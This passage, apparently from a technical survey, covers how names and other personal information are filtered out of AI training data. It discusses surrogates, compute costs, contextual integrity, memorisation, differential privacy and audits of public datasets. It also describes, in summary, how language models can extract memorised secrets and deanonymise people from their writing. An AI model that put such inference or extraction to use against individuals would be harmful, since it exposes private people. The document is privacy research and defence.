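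The simulation spread misses at random, but filters don't miss unusual names at random. If a filter misses all seven mentions of Sandy in a note where the other names get varied surrogates, Sandy would be the only name that never changes, so it would obviously be real. With consistent surrogates, the same note would look normal. Varying the surrogates therefore helps hide occasional misses but could make repeated ones easier to spot.

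Most of these tests assume that the attacker can read the cleaned documents. Someone who can only query a model trained on them has less to go on, but placeholders can still make missed names stand out. *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* (2020) shows this for word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the words in a corpus. Embeddings built from medical notes with the names removed could expose names that the filter had missed. Surrogates would make the real names harder to pick out by adding many invented names to the vocabulary. However, a real name that survives in dozens of documents may be easier to extract than surrogates that each appear once, so a name that a model produces readily would be more likely to be real.

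Surrogates may also protect people with unusual names less well. Stanford's system matches a surrogate to the gender of the original name but not to its ethnic origin. If most surrogates are common American names, an attacker could reasonably guess that a rare foreign surname is a real one the filter missed. Surrogates would then give the least protection to the people whose names detectors are most likely to miss.

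Replacing a name with a surrogate does not hide a person if the rest of the text identifies them. Osborne and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-3 identified 72.6% of 20 celebrities from short descriptions. After researchers replaced the names and other identifiers with consistent surrogates, it identified none at first, but 69.4% with a better prompt. Private individuals are much harder to recognise than celebrities, though a neighbour or colleague may need only a few details to recognise them.

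## The cost of running a classifier over a whole corpus

Even a good detector is no use if running it on the training data takes too much computing power. Subramani and colleagues call model-based tools such as Presidio "infeasibly slow" for pretraining corpora. Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier to remove medical text and report that running it takes a small fraction of the computing power used for pretraining.

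The two claims conflict less than they seem to. Subramani and colleagues give no timings, and they were looking for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Presidio finds these only slightly better than pattern rules do, so the extra computation would have gained them little. Names can't be found with such lightweight rules, so for names it matters how much computation Presidio needs.

### Detection as a share of training

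Developers usually estimate computing costs by counting arithmetic operations. A model needs about two operations per parameter to read one token. Training needs about six, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes roughly twice as much work as reading. A classifier with $n$ parameters therefore needs about $2nD$ operations to read a corpus of $D$ tokens, and training a model with $N$ parameters on the same corpus needs about $6ND$. The classifier's share is

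$$\frac{2nD}{6ND} = \frac{n}{3N}$$

The table gives the extra compute as a percentage of training compute. The size of the corpus cancels out, so this percentage depends only on the sizes of the classifier and the model being trained.

| Classifier | Training 1.8 billion parameters | Training 7 billion | Training 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 224 million | 4% | 1% | 0.1% |
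| 9 billion | 167% | 43% | 4% |

Rathi and Radford's 224-million-parameter classifier joins two models that read the text in opposite directions. If each has 224 million parameters, the percentages double. The largest model they trained had 1.8 billion parameters, so by this formula, running the classifier took 4% to 8% as much compute as training that model. The fraction becomes very small only for larger models.

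The paper also calls running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus "prohibitively expensive", because it would have cost more than training the paper's own model. For a company training a 70-billion-parameter model, it would add about 4% to the training cost, which is affordable if privacy matters enough.

The formula assumes that the classifier and the model process the same amount of text. If a developer classifies ten tokens of raw web text for every one used in training, the classifier's share of compute is ten times what the formula gives. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those active parameters count. OpenAI Privacy Filter uses 50 million of its 1.5 billion parameters at a time, according to OpenAI.

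### How slow the existing tools are

In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) timed Presidio on invented CVs averaging 523 characters, running it on an ordinary processor. Presidio took 37.6 milliseconds per CV, while pattern rules took 0.2. It spent much of that time on grammatical analysis that isn't needed to find names. When they ran only spaCy's name tagger alongside the pattern rules, the time fell to 13.5 milliseconds and the system still caught everything. The CVs all followed one template, so the speeds are more informative than the perfect recall.

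Presidio would take about 16,000 hours on one processor core to scan the 800-gigabyte corpus that Subramani and colleagues searched, or about ten days on a machine with 64 cores. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size Meta used for Llama 3, would take about 1.2 million core-hours if a token averages four characters. At an assumed price of five cents per core-hour, that would cost $60,000. This might be too expensive for a university group, but not for a company that can afford to train on 15 trillion tokens.

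### What real runs have cost

BigCode, an open research project, used a detector with about 125 million parameters to look for names, email addresses, passwords and similar items in the training data of a code-writing model. *StarCoder* (2023) reports that searching the 815 gigabytes of code and online discussions took 800 GPU hours. Training the model, which had 15.5 billion parameters, took 320,256 GPU hours, so detection added about 0.25% to the GPU time.

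The formula gives almost the same figure, 0.27%, but the match is partly luck. The model trained on one trillion tokens, or about four passes through the data, while the detector read the data once. Accounting for the extra passes, the formula predicts less than 0.1%. The detector presumably used the GPUs less efficiently than training did, and a developer planning a similar run should allow for this lower efficiency.

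Preparing the detector took more resources than running it. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), pattern rules and commercial software had not performed well enough, so the project paid 1,399 people in 35 countries about $27 each, or $38,000 in total, to mark personal information in 12,000 files. Pretraining the language model inside the detector then took about 3,000 GPU-hours, nearly four times as many as the search. Even so, the GPU time for preparing and running the detector came to 1.2% of what training the main model used. The project later reused the detector unchanged on another corpus, described in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024).

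Some of the savings came from skipping difficult cases. The team dropped non-English discussions because the detector could not handle names in them accurately. To reduce false alarms, the team also ignored any name without a space, so it would remove "John McCarthy" but not "McCarthy" by itself.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller breakdown of the compute used to filter out text about dangerous biology. The filter took 0.83% as much compute as training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. More than two-thirds of the filter's compute went to larger models that labeled documents and wrote extra training examples for the classifier. Running the classifier took only about 0.25% as much compute as training the model.

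The classifier took little compute to run because a list of technical terms had already cleared about 92% of the documents, so it only had to read the rest. A similar list probably wouldn't work for names, because few web pages mention virology but almost every page has a capitalised word that might be a surname. If the classifier, which has 395 million parameters, had read every document, it would have used an estimated 2% of the compute used for training.

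Some developers still use only pattern rules. *Dolma* (2024), a corpus of three trillion tokens, was searched for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German-first model with 2.7 billion parameters whose developers removed contact details and bank numbers from its training data, but not names. Running a detector the size of OpenAI's would have added about 0.6% to the cost of training that model, so computing power alone hardly explains why the developers left names in.

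### Costs outside the formula

People have to label new examples for each new kind of text, and often for each language. OpenAI (2026) warns in its filter's model card that accuracy may drop on non-English text and text in non-Latin alphabets. If every language needed as much labelling as BigCode's source code did, labelling 50 languages would cost nearly $2 million. Having a larger model write the labels is cheaper, but someone who reads the language still needs to check them.

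Changing what counts as private can also mean searching the whole corpus again. OpenAI's filter cannot take a new definition as an instruction, so a developer who wants to protect the names of dead people as well as living ones, for example, may have to fine-tune it and rerun it. Storing every detection with its type and score would avoid some repeat runs, because the developer could apply a lower threshold without running the classifier again, but it would not help with types of information the classifier never learned to mark. The stored detections would also need protecting, because they would be a catalogue of private information.

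Filtering audio takes more compute than filtering text because the developer has to transcribe the recordings first. Speech models are also small, so the recogniser may be as large as the model being trained. If so, $n$ equals $N$, and transcription takes a third as much compute as one training pass over the recordings. Pretraining usually makes several passes, which lowers transcription's share of the compute, but the share is still likely to be far higher than for text. If the developer needs the transcripts anyway, only the name tagger adds compute.

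### Teaching a small classifier with a larger model

Rathi and Radford kept computing costs down by using a large model only to create labels. They ran Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on a sample of text and used a sparse autoencoder to break its internal activity into thousands of features that each respond to a particular theme. Another language model picked out about 600 medical features. A token counted as medical if at least two of these responded strongly, or if one responded at all and the neighbouring token already counted as medical.

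A small classifier trained on 8.2 million tokens to reproduce Gemma's labels reached an F1 score of 0.894 on educational web pages, compared with 0.812 for a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters. Even a model with 65 million parameters, pretrained on educational text, scored 0.834. A developer looking for names in medical calls might likewise do better with a small model pretrained on similar conversations. But the F1 scores measure agreement with Gemma's labels, which contain errors.

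Removing medical tokens did less harm than removing whole documents because medical words were spread thinly through the corpus. About 77% of documents contained at least one medical token, so removing every such document would have discarded most of the corpus. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical.

Rathi and Radford tested how much classifier errors matter by flipping some of the labels at random, so that medical tokens stayed in and harmless ones were removed. The first few added errors made filtering much less effective, and further errors mattered less and less. Lowering the threshold can make up for a weak classifier, but it also removes more harmless text. In these tests they removed up to half of all tokens, and the models became worse at every subject, though larger models recovered some of the loss by learning more from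 the remaining text.

### Whether the medical results apply to names

Filtering out names takes as little computing power as filtering out medical text, because a classifier needs the same amount whatever it looks for, but it may be less effective. Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicted medical text overall, and a few missed sentences about diabetes barely change that result. Someone's surname and illness may appear in only a few dozen sentences. If the filter misses them all, the model may learn everything the corpus contains about that patient, and the average result would still look excellent.

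Filtering medical text became more effective as the models grew, but filtering names may become less effective, because larger models memorise personal details from fewer mentions, as Wei and colleagues found with their invented biographies. Rathi and Radford themselves warn that a large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

Names are easier in one respect. If they make up 2% of a corpus, a developer could lower the threshold until half of all detections were false alarms and still lose only another 2% of the text. That is much better than losing half the corpus, though the false alarms would repeatedly remove words such as "brown" and "may".

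Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, come closest to testing this on names. They used a Flair tagger to replace the names of people, places and other entities with placeholders such as "PERSON184", then pretrained models with up to 3 billion parameters from scratch. They checked 50 documents and estimate that the tagger found 87% of the names. The models nevertheless did little better than guessing when answering factual questions from memory.

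This does not show that the missed names were safe. Cohen and colleagues put placeholders in the test questions too, so a question about where James Madison was born would reach the model without his name, whereas an attacker would type the real name. No model could answer the question with the placeholder, whatever it had memorised. The names that stayed in the text were also mostly rare, so general-knowledge questions would seldom be about them.

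### What a model loses without names

The experiment is better evidence about usefulness. When Cohen and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their models did better than models trained on the original text. Among models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, theirs scored 56.7% against 49.8% on SQuAD, a reading test, and 30.6% against 25.9% on questions that people had typed into Google. Removing names evidently did not stop the models from learning to find answers in a passage. The comparison may overstate their advantage, however, because placeholders in both the passage and the question make the two easier to match.

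A model pretrained without any names lacks knowledge of public figures, so it cannot say who wrote a novel or which president signed a law unless someone gives it a document to read. That may be acceptable in a hospital's note-taking system, but not in a general chatbot. *KLUE* (2021), which introduced tests and pretrained models for Korean, also describes a trade-off between removing personal information and model quality. Its developers removed only 16 types of personal information that pattern rules could find.

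OpenAI designed its filter to avoid this loss by masking private people's names and leaving public information in place. The filter has to use the surrounding words to distinguish James Madison the president from a patient with the same name, and OpenAI acknowledges that the filter sometimes removes public figures by mistake. If it mistook a private person for a public figure, that person's name would stay in the data.

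Removing names from training data can leave a speech recognition model almost unable to transcribe them. Blau, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Using Text Injection to Improve Recognition of Personal Identifiers in Speech*, trained a model only on 5,000 hours of medical dictation with all identifying details silenced. It transcribed 1% of spoken names correctly, compared with 96% of medical terms. Flechl and colleagues found a much smaller loss of accuracy after silencing names in medical conversations.

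Blau and colleagues then put invented names into the transcripts and trained the model on that text as well, without recording anyone saying them. Recognition of names rose to 18%. This is easier than using synthetic speech, as Flechl and colleagues did, but it recovered less of the loss.

Adding ordinary speech helped far more. A model trained on general recordings, mainly online videos with captions, recognised 59% of names. Adding medical dictation with the names silenced reduced this to 53%, and "Oliver Barry Matthews" was transcribed as "All of our bearing math uses". With invented names in the medical text, recognition reached 61%, slightly above the 59% without medical data. This did not require the patients' real names, but the general recordings still contained other people's names. A developer who silenced those too would lose much of what kept recognition above 50%.

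## Whether sensitive content can be listed in advance

A filter's developer has to specify what it should detect. Critics of sanitisation argue that nobody can do this completely, because people write secrets in unexpected ways and because the same words can be private in one context and public in another. One response is to remove every name without judging which are sensitive. Another is to limit what a model can memorise from any text, which requires no list.

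### Secrets that no rule describes

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) inserted the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" once into five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model completed the number.

A developer could use a blocklist, a list of words or patterns to delete, to remove anything shaped like a social security number. But people mistype numbers and sometimes spell them out. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) give the example of someone who writes that "the first 2 digits are two two" and continues in words. Carlini and colleagues conclude that a blocklist can never be complete. They still recommend sanitising data at every opportunity, which is sensible because an incomplete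 filter can prevent most leaks.

They also tried to find secrets without describing them. They split the training data into two parts with no overlap, trained a model on each and deleted any sentence to which the two models gave very different probabilities. Both models should give an ordinary sentence about the same probability, because both have learned ordinary English. A secret that appears in only one part should get a high probability from the model that memorised it and a low one from the other.

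The method missed some secrets, and Carlini and colleagues warn that it is unsound if the same secret appears twice. They don't explain why, but the likely reason is that each part may then contain a copy. Both models memorise the secret, they agree about it, and the method leaves it in. If each of $k$ copies lands in either part at random, the chance that they all land in the same one is

$$2^{1-k}$$

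If the training data is split at random into two equal parts, the chance that all copies of a secret land in the same part is 50% for two copies and about 6% for five. The method would therefore be worst at finding repeated secrets, which models memorise most readily. A developer could avoid this by putting all copies of a secret in the same part, but would have to know the secret already.

### One name in three settings

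Even a detector that found every name could not determine which ones to remove. Brown and colleagues base this objection on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, information is private or public only relative to a setting, and each setting has its own expectations about who may tell what to whom. Those expectations depend on five things: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. A change in any one can turn an acceptable disclosure into a violation.

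Suppose a man named Daniel Reed appears in a phone book, a newspaper's court report and a clinic note. All three refer to him but otherwise differ.

| | Phone book | Court report | Clinic note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Phone company | Newspaper | His doctor |
| Recipient | Anyone in the area | The paper's readers | Staff who treat him |
| Information | Address and phone number | His evidence as a witness | His illness |
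| Terms | He can opt out | The trial was open to the public | Confidential |

A name tagger would mark "Daniel Reed" in all three. The model may reveal his illness if the developer keeps every mention, but deleting them all would also remove a public record that nobody asked to hide.

A rule for each source would solve much of this, since a developer normally knows whether a file came from a hospital or a phone company. It works less well on scraped web pages, where someone might copy Reed's address from the phone book into a post urging people to threaten him for testifying. Every fact in that post was already public, but its new audience and purpose make it dangerous.

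Training a chatbot on a text also changes who can receive the information in it. Brown and colleagues describe a software developer who put a name, address and phone number on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as contact details. Researchers later extracted those details from a language model. The developer had published them for people interested in the code, but a model might output them to anyone, for any reason.

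Some private information has no name next to it. In another of their examples, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob replies with a question about custody of her children. Deleting Alice's messages leaves Bob's reply in the data. If Bob later asks Charlie "Did you hear she's getting a divorce?", a name tagger finds nothing to remove, although Charlie knows who "she" is.

Part of this argument is out of date. Brown and colleagues were writing about the taggers and classifiers of 2022, which they thought could not infer a divorce from a question about custody. A current language model can do that easily. But they also point out that the relevant context may not be in the text, in which case even a person could not judge whether the text is sensitive. An entry that reads "Daniel Reed, Tuesday, 3 p.m." could come from a barber's diary or a cancer clinic's, and even a more capable detector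 could not determine which if nothing else on the page indicated it.

### Mentions that become sensitive later

A developer could judge every mention correctly at the time of training and still be wrong later, because a harmless mention can become sensitive. For example, a running club's website might name Anna Cole as its treasurer when a model is trained on it. If she later leaves a violent partner and a court orders that her whereabouts stay secret, the club can take down the page, but the model may still connect her with the club's town. An old mention could also become sensitive if a witness is threatened or a person asks for it to be erased.

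Ishihara notes that some news articles become private after publication and warns that language models could turn into unintended archives. Brown and colleagues make the same point about posts that people later edit or delete.

Secrets can also become public. Brown and colleagues discuss the Panama Papers, leaked documents about shell companies that some 300 journalists investigated in secret for over a year. The journalists then published their findings, but their sources' identities have to stay secret more or less forever. The journalists' emails would have contained both kinds of secret, perhaps often in the same message. Brown and colleagues conclude that any privacy claim based on sanitisation is always out of date.

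That conclusion applies only to names that the developer chose to keep, since a later court order cannot make a model reveal a name that the filter removed from its training data. The developer can add Anna Cole to the list for the next model, but the existing model has already trained on her name, and other people may have downloaded copies of that model.

Brown and colleagues would instead train models only on text that people explicitly intended for the public, both now and in the future. This would exclude private messages, leaked files and medical notes, which contain many of the most harmful secrets. But this approach replaces a list of names with a list of sources, and someone still has to judge each source. It also would not have helped Anna Cole, because her club intended its page for the public.

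### What remains after removing every name

Removing all names avoids most of these judgements. The developer no longer has to guess which mentions are private or will become so, but the model loses its knowledge of public figures, and the remaining text may still identify people.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a language model can work out about a person from their writing. The researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users and labelled personal details such as each user's location, age, occupation and income. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, got 85.5% of the details right on its first guess. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places them in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

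Staab and colleagues then ran a commercial tool from Microsoft over the comments to remove names, places, organisations, dates, ages and other numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. The tool helped most with details that people had stated openly, where accuracy across the attributes tested fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. For details of medium difficulty, which took some reasoning, accuracy fell only from 77.9% to 64.2%. For the hardest details it fell from 69.2% to 61.5%, but those percentages are consistent with a sample of 13 labels, in which case the drop is one correct answer.

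The researchers chose the labels by reading the comments, sometimes with the help of a search engine, so the experiment measures how well GPT-4 matches a careful human reader, who may also be wrong. Still, anonymisation is meant to defeat careful readers, and GPT-4 did the work for about a hundredth of the cost. No practical filter would remove phrases like "hook turn", because any local word or habit can be a clue. Brown and colleagues expect that a filter strict enough to remove every such clue might have to delete almost all the text.

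Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, identified particular people, which goes further than inferring their city and approximate age. They gave a language model agent internet access and either text from pseudonymous users of Hacker News, a technology forum, or interviews from Anthropic Interviewer, a project in which people answered an AI system's questions. The agent identified people with high precision, doing work that would take a human investigator hours.

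They also built a way to match people between two large collections of text. A language model extracts revealing details from each person's writing, and a search finds people in the other collection with similar details. The model then compares the best candidates and rejects false matches. In one test, they matched people across Reddit communities that discuss films. In another, they split one person's Reddit history by date and tried to match the two halves.

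A masked clinic note is harder to trace to a person than a forum history. It is shorter, someone other than the patient wrote it, and it can lead to a name only if the patient has revealed the same details elsewhere. Most patients probably haven't, but those who write publicly about a rare illness have. The results also concern text that the attacker already has. Someone who can only query a pretrained model must first get it to reproduce the note, which is harder because most notes appear only once or a few times in the training data.

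### Whether models memorise the remaining clues

Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs*, tested whether a model memorises identifying details after names are removed. They fine-tuned small versions of BERT and GPT-2 on hospital discharge summaries. In one copy of the data, they replaced direct identifiers, such as names, with "X" but left indirect identifiers, which are details that could help identify a patient when combined. Models trained on this copy still learned to produce indirect identifiers as training went on, although they produced far fewer identifying terms in total than models trained on the original records.

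The experiment probably exaggerates the risk in pretraining. The models trained on the same records up to 64 times, and Boutet and Magnana counted an identifying term as leaked even when it appeared in the wrong place, so a town that the model had simply learned to expect in hospital notes would count. But the result means that replacing names with a placeholder does not stop a model from learning the details around them.

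Their remedy was to reset half of the neurons in the model's last layer and then retrain it without having it predict the sensitive terms. This sharply reduced leaks, but it still requires someone to list those terms in advance. When they tried it on an ordinary pretrained BERT model, leaks of the rarest listed terms rose slightly. They suspect that once the model stops predicting the common terms, it becomes more likely to predict the rare ones. Private people's details are usually rare, so the method may protect them least.

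A model can sometimes learn a fact that no passage in its training data states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could recover censored information from scattered hints. They gave five real cities labels such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of each city's distance and direction from places at least 2,000 kilometres away. The distances contained small random errors. When asked which city a label stood for, the model was right 56% of the time. It could also answer questions about the country and its food, without seeing the distances again.

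By analogy, a developer might delete every statement that Daniel Reed has Lyme disease but leave dozens of pages about his tick bite, his antibiotics and his support group, and a model might infer the illness from them. But the experiment used about 5,000 statements about each city, in a small dataset made for the purpose, and few private people leave that many clues about one secret. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable and thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to show it in more realistic settings. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on each task where they compared the two, so today's models may be considerably better at it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes related findings, including that models can infer which sources in their training data are reliable and learn more from those.

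This kind of inference can't recover a name that is missing from the training data. GPT-3.5 could answer "Paris" because Paris appeared in its training data. If "Daniel Reed" never appears in the corpus, the model can't link the clues to that name, and an attacker has to make the link using other sources. Removing every name therefore protects people, but it doesn't make them fully anonymous. The protection is weakest for people whose circumstances are unusual and who are named in other sources.

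### Limiting what any example can teach

Some training methods need no list because they treat all text or audio alike. Word Dropout, an early one, deletes random words from speech data. Gradient clipping, which caps how much a single training example can change the model, worked better. Wang and colleagues found that it nearly eliminated memorisation of planted recordings. It hardly reduced the accuracy of their 600-million-parameter speech recogniser, but it more than halved the training speed. In a model half that size, it slowed training by only 30% but raised the word error rate from 4.44% to 4.95%.

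A version that needs less computation caps the average change from the handful of recordings on each chip. According to *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better*, this lowered the word error rate on LibriSpeech's harder test set from 3.99% to 3.80%. It also reduced errors on sets of rare words from Google's voice search by about 4% in relative terms in two models. This is encouraging for developers who need names in their transcripts, since most names are rare words.

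The privacy result is harder to interpret. When a sped-up planted recording had appeared four times or fewer in training, the clipped model output no text for it. That is a sensible response to unintelligible speech, but it is weak evidence about whether the model would memorise a surname spoken clearly in an ordinary sentence.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds a mathematical guarantee. At each step of training, the usual method clips every example's gradient and then adds enough random noise to hide the effect of any one example. Let $A$ be the training method, $D$ a dataset and $D'$ the same dataset with one example removed. The method is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible trained models,

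$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. When $\varepsilon$ is small, an attacker can hardly tell whether the model trained on the example. The number $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

Carlini and colleagues tested this on the same kind of small model, again with one planted secret. The table gives some of their results. A secret that the model has not memorised typically has an exposure of about 1, and a lower test loss means a better model.

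| Training | $\varepsilon$ | Test loss | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no guarantee | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| Private, little noise | 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Private, more noise | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Private, most noise | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

The secret could be extracted only from the model trained without differential privacy. An $\varepsilon$ of a billion provides no meaningful privacy guarantee, yet training with it prevented almost as much memorisation as the strictest setting. Gradient clipping was probably responsible for most of this effect, which fits the later results in speech. However, training with differential privacy was 10 to 100 times slower.

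Google has since used differential privacy for the whole pretraining of a language model. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe the 1-billion-parameter model in *VaultGemma*. It trained on the same 13-trillion-token dataset as an earlier Google model, Gemma 2. They tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of the training data and checking whether it wrote the next 50, exactly or with small differences. They found no memorised text, but found some in every ordinary Gemma model they tested.

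Diwan, Wang and Alabi object in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this test probably misses the sequences a model is most likely to memorise. That seems right, because a random sample of a million passages from a corpus this large will contain few that repeat often or are unusually distinctive. The test also looks for long runs of text, so it would not detect a model that connects a name to an illness in its own words.

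Private training considerably reduced VaultGemma's recall of facts. It scored 11.2% on a set of trivia questions, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3, a newer ordinary model of about the same size. Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Some loss of this kind is hard to avoid, because a method that treats all text alike cannot distinguish a rare fact about a minor novelist from a rare fact about a patient.

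### Why the guarantee weakens when a name is repeated

VaultGemma's guarantee has an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may contain part of a document or several short ones. It doesn't cover a person. If a patient appears in $k$ sequences, removing her completely means removing them one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the limit for all of them is

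$$\left(e^{\varepsilon}\right)^k = e^{k\varepsilon}$$

Suppose an attacker would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting her exact details from a model that wasn't trained on them. With an $\varepsilon$ of 2, and ignoring $\delta$, which is too small to matter here, the guarantee sets these limits on the attacker's chance of success.

| Sequences that mention her | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|
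| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 135,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 5 | 1 in 45 |
| 7 | No limit |

Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three. The guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate example, so a single page about her could be enough to reach the last row.

These are worst-case limits, and the experiment with an $\varepsilon$ of a billion suggests that real leakage is usually far lower. Brown and colleagues also note that such guarantees tend to be loose. But beyond a few mentions, a developer who wants to reassure the patient has to rely on tests like the one Diwan and colleagues criticise. Repetition may also help explain why the differentially private model Lukas and colleagues tested still leaked some personal information.

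Brown and colleagues argue that widely repeated information is often private, which means the weakening can cause harm. Hundreds of employees may know a company's credit card number, and members of a support group may tell each other their secrets. A patient with a long illness may have dozens of confidential medical notes.

A developer could instead define one example as everything a single user wrote. This works well for something like a search history, but it doesn't cover what other people write about that user. Removing all of Alice's messages would still leave Bob's message to Charlie about her divorce. To protect Alice fully, an example would have to include every passage about her, whoever wrote it. The developer would then have to find all those passages, which is the same problem as with a name filter.

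Filtering and differential privacy are therefore more useful together. Google also filtered some personal information out of VaultGemma's data before training. If a filter cuts a patient's mentions from 20 to one, the privacy guarantee again meaningfully limits what the model can reveal about her. The combination protects a patient much less if the filter misses her unusual surname every time, because all 20 mentions stay in the data and the guarantee is too weak to cover them.

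## Audits of training corpora and of released models

Most of the evidence so far comes from data that researchers prepared for an experiment. Auditors instead examine datasets and models already in use. They search a dataset for personal information that its curators left in, or query a model to find out what it has memorised.

### Faces that a filter missed

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. People had downloaded the DataComp datasets about 2.2 million times. The curators published a table of links and captions, and a script that downloads the images and blurs faces by default. They located the faces with SCRFD, a free detector that found 91% of faces in their own test.

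Nobody can look through 12.8 billion images, so Hong and colleagues worked from samples. For faces, they drew 100,000 images at random and ran Rekognition, a commercial detector from Amazon, over them. It reported faces in 1,445 images where SCRFD had found none. They then looked at each of these images. There were real human faces in 854, drawings or cartoons in 357, and no face at all in 234. Scaled up to the full dataset, this gives

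$$12.8 \text{ billion} \times \frac{854}{100{,}000} \approx 109 \text{ million}$$

images with a face that the filter missed. Another random sample would give a slightly different number, so they report a range of 100 million to 119 million. Their headline figure of at least 100 million is the bottom of that range.

The true number is probably higher, because the count leaves out faces that both detectors missed and images in which SCRFD found one face but missed another. Most of the missed faces were smaller than about 20 by 20 pixels, which makes them hard to recognise. But a name appeared in the image or caption in 52 of the 854 cases, which would be nearly 7 million images in the full dataset, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13.

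### Names that nobody filtered

The curators also removed sexual and toxic content, but they did not search the captions for names, addresses or identity numbers. For this part of the audit, Hong and colleagues used a random 0.1% of the dataset, 12.8 million images and captions, so each item they found represents about a thousand in the full dataset. They ran Presidio on the captions and on any text that character recognition software could read in the images.

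Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million images, but many of the detections were false. Hong and colleagues also searched for about 48,000 well-known living people and found them in only about 113,000 samples, so most of the detections must be mistakes or the names of less famous people. They do not estimate how many are mistakes.

Narrower searches, checked by hand, gave more reliable figures. They found 142 samples that paired someone's full name with their religion, race or ethnicity, or sexual orientation. One caption named a high school student who had attended a queer event. The student had given the photograph to a news site for an article, presumably without expecting it to become training data. Many of the other samples described celebrities or religious leaders, for whom this information was already public. Faces appeared in 139 of the 142 images,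 and the curators' script would have blurred them in 119, but the names and descriptions would still be readable in the captions.

A search of the image text for words such as "resume" and "curriculum vitae" led to 3,634 images that were still online. Of these, 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that was not an obvious fake. Hong and colleagues counted only the 168 they could match to an online profile or news article by at least three details, such as a job title, city or graduation year. That count corresponds to between 136,000 and 200,000 such images in the full dataset.

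This too is a lower bound, since the keyword search missed some résumés and the matching rule excluded anyone without a public profile. If all 805 belonged to real people, the total would be about 800,000. Most of the 168 included contact details such as a phone number or email address. Some listed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the person's children.

A filter can find a name in a picture of a résumé only after other software turns it into text, as with a name in a recording. Names can also appear in the metadata that cameras attach to photographs, which the download script extracts. About 102,000 images in the subset had location tags. Of the 5,000 that Hong and colleagues examined, 28.6% gave precise coordinates, and about 6% of those also included a full name. This suggests that the full dataset contains roughly 1.75 million images with both, although the name may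 often be the photographer's.

Taking an image off the web does not remove its caption from the dataset. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the subset no longer worked, about a fifth of them because the website refused access. The captions for the broken links were still in the table, and anyone who had downloaded the images earlier could still have them.

A small random sample is good for estimating large totals but poor for ruling anything out. The chance that a 0.1% sample contains none of the $k$ images of a particular person is

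$$0.999^k$$

If someone appears in five images, there is a 99.5% chance that the sample includes none of them. Even for someone who appears in 3,000 images, the chance is 5%. An audit like this can show that a dataset contains many people's résumés, but it can't show that a particular person's résumé is absent. The text searches also covered only English, so they would have missed most descriptions of people in other languages.

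### Contact details in the Pile

Subramani and colleagues could examine both the Pile and the Pythia models, which were trained on it, because the Pile is public. The corpus contains 383 billion tokens from 22 sources, including research papers, web pages and video subtitles.

One audit compared newly written pattern rules for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with an older set. Of the 1,750 detections checked by hand, 1,000 came from the new rules, and only 483 of those were real. Many strings of digits look like phone numbers but aren't. For example, 2147483647, the largest whole number that many programs can store, begins with 214, a Dallas area code.

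The table gives estimates of how many real items in each category the whole corpus contains, based on the share of hand-checked items that were real. It also shows how often Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model exactly reproduced the hand-checked items when given the text before them.

| Type | Detections | Estimated real | Reproduced exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 19.6% |
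| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 14.2% |
| US and Canadian phone numbers | 1.3 million | 278,000 | 3.3% |
| The same, with country code | 172,000 | 29,000 | 4.9% |

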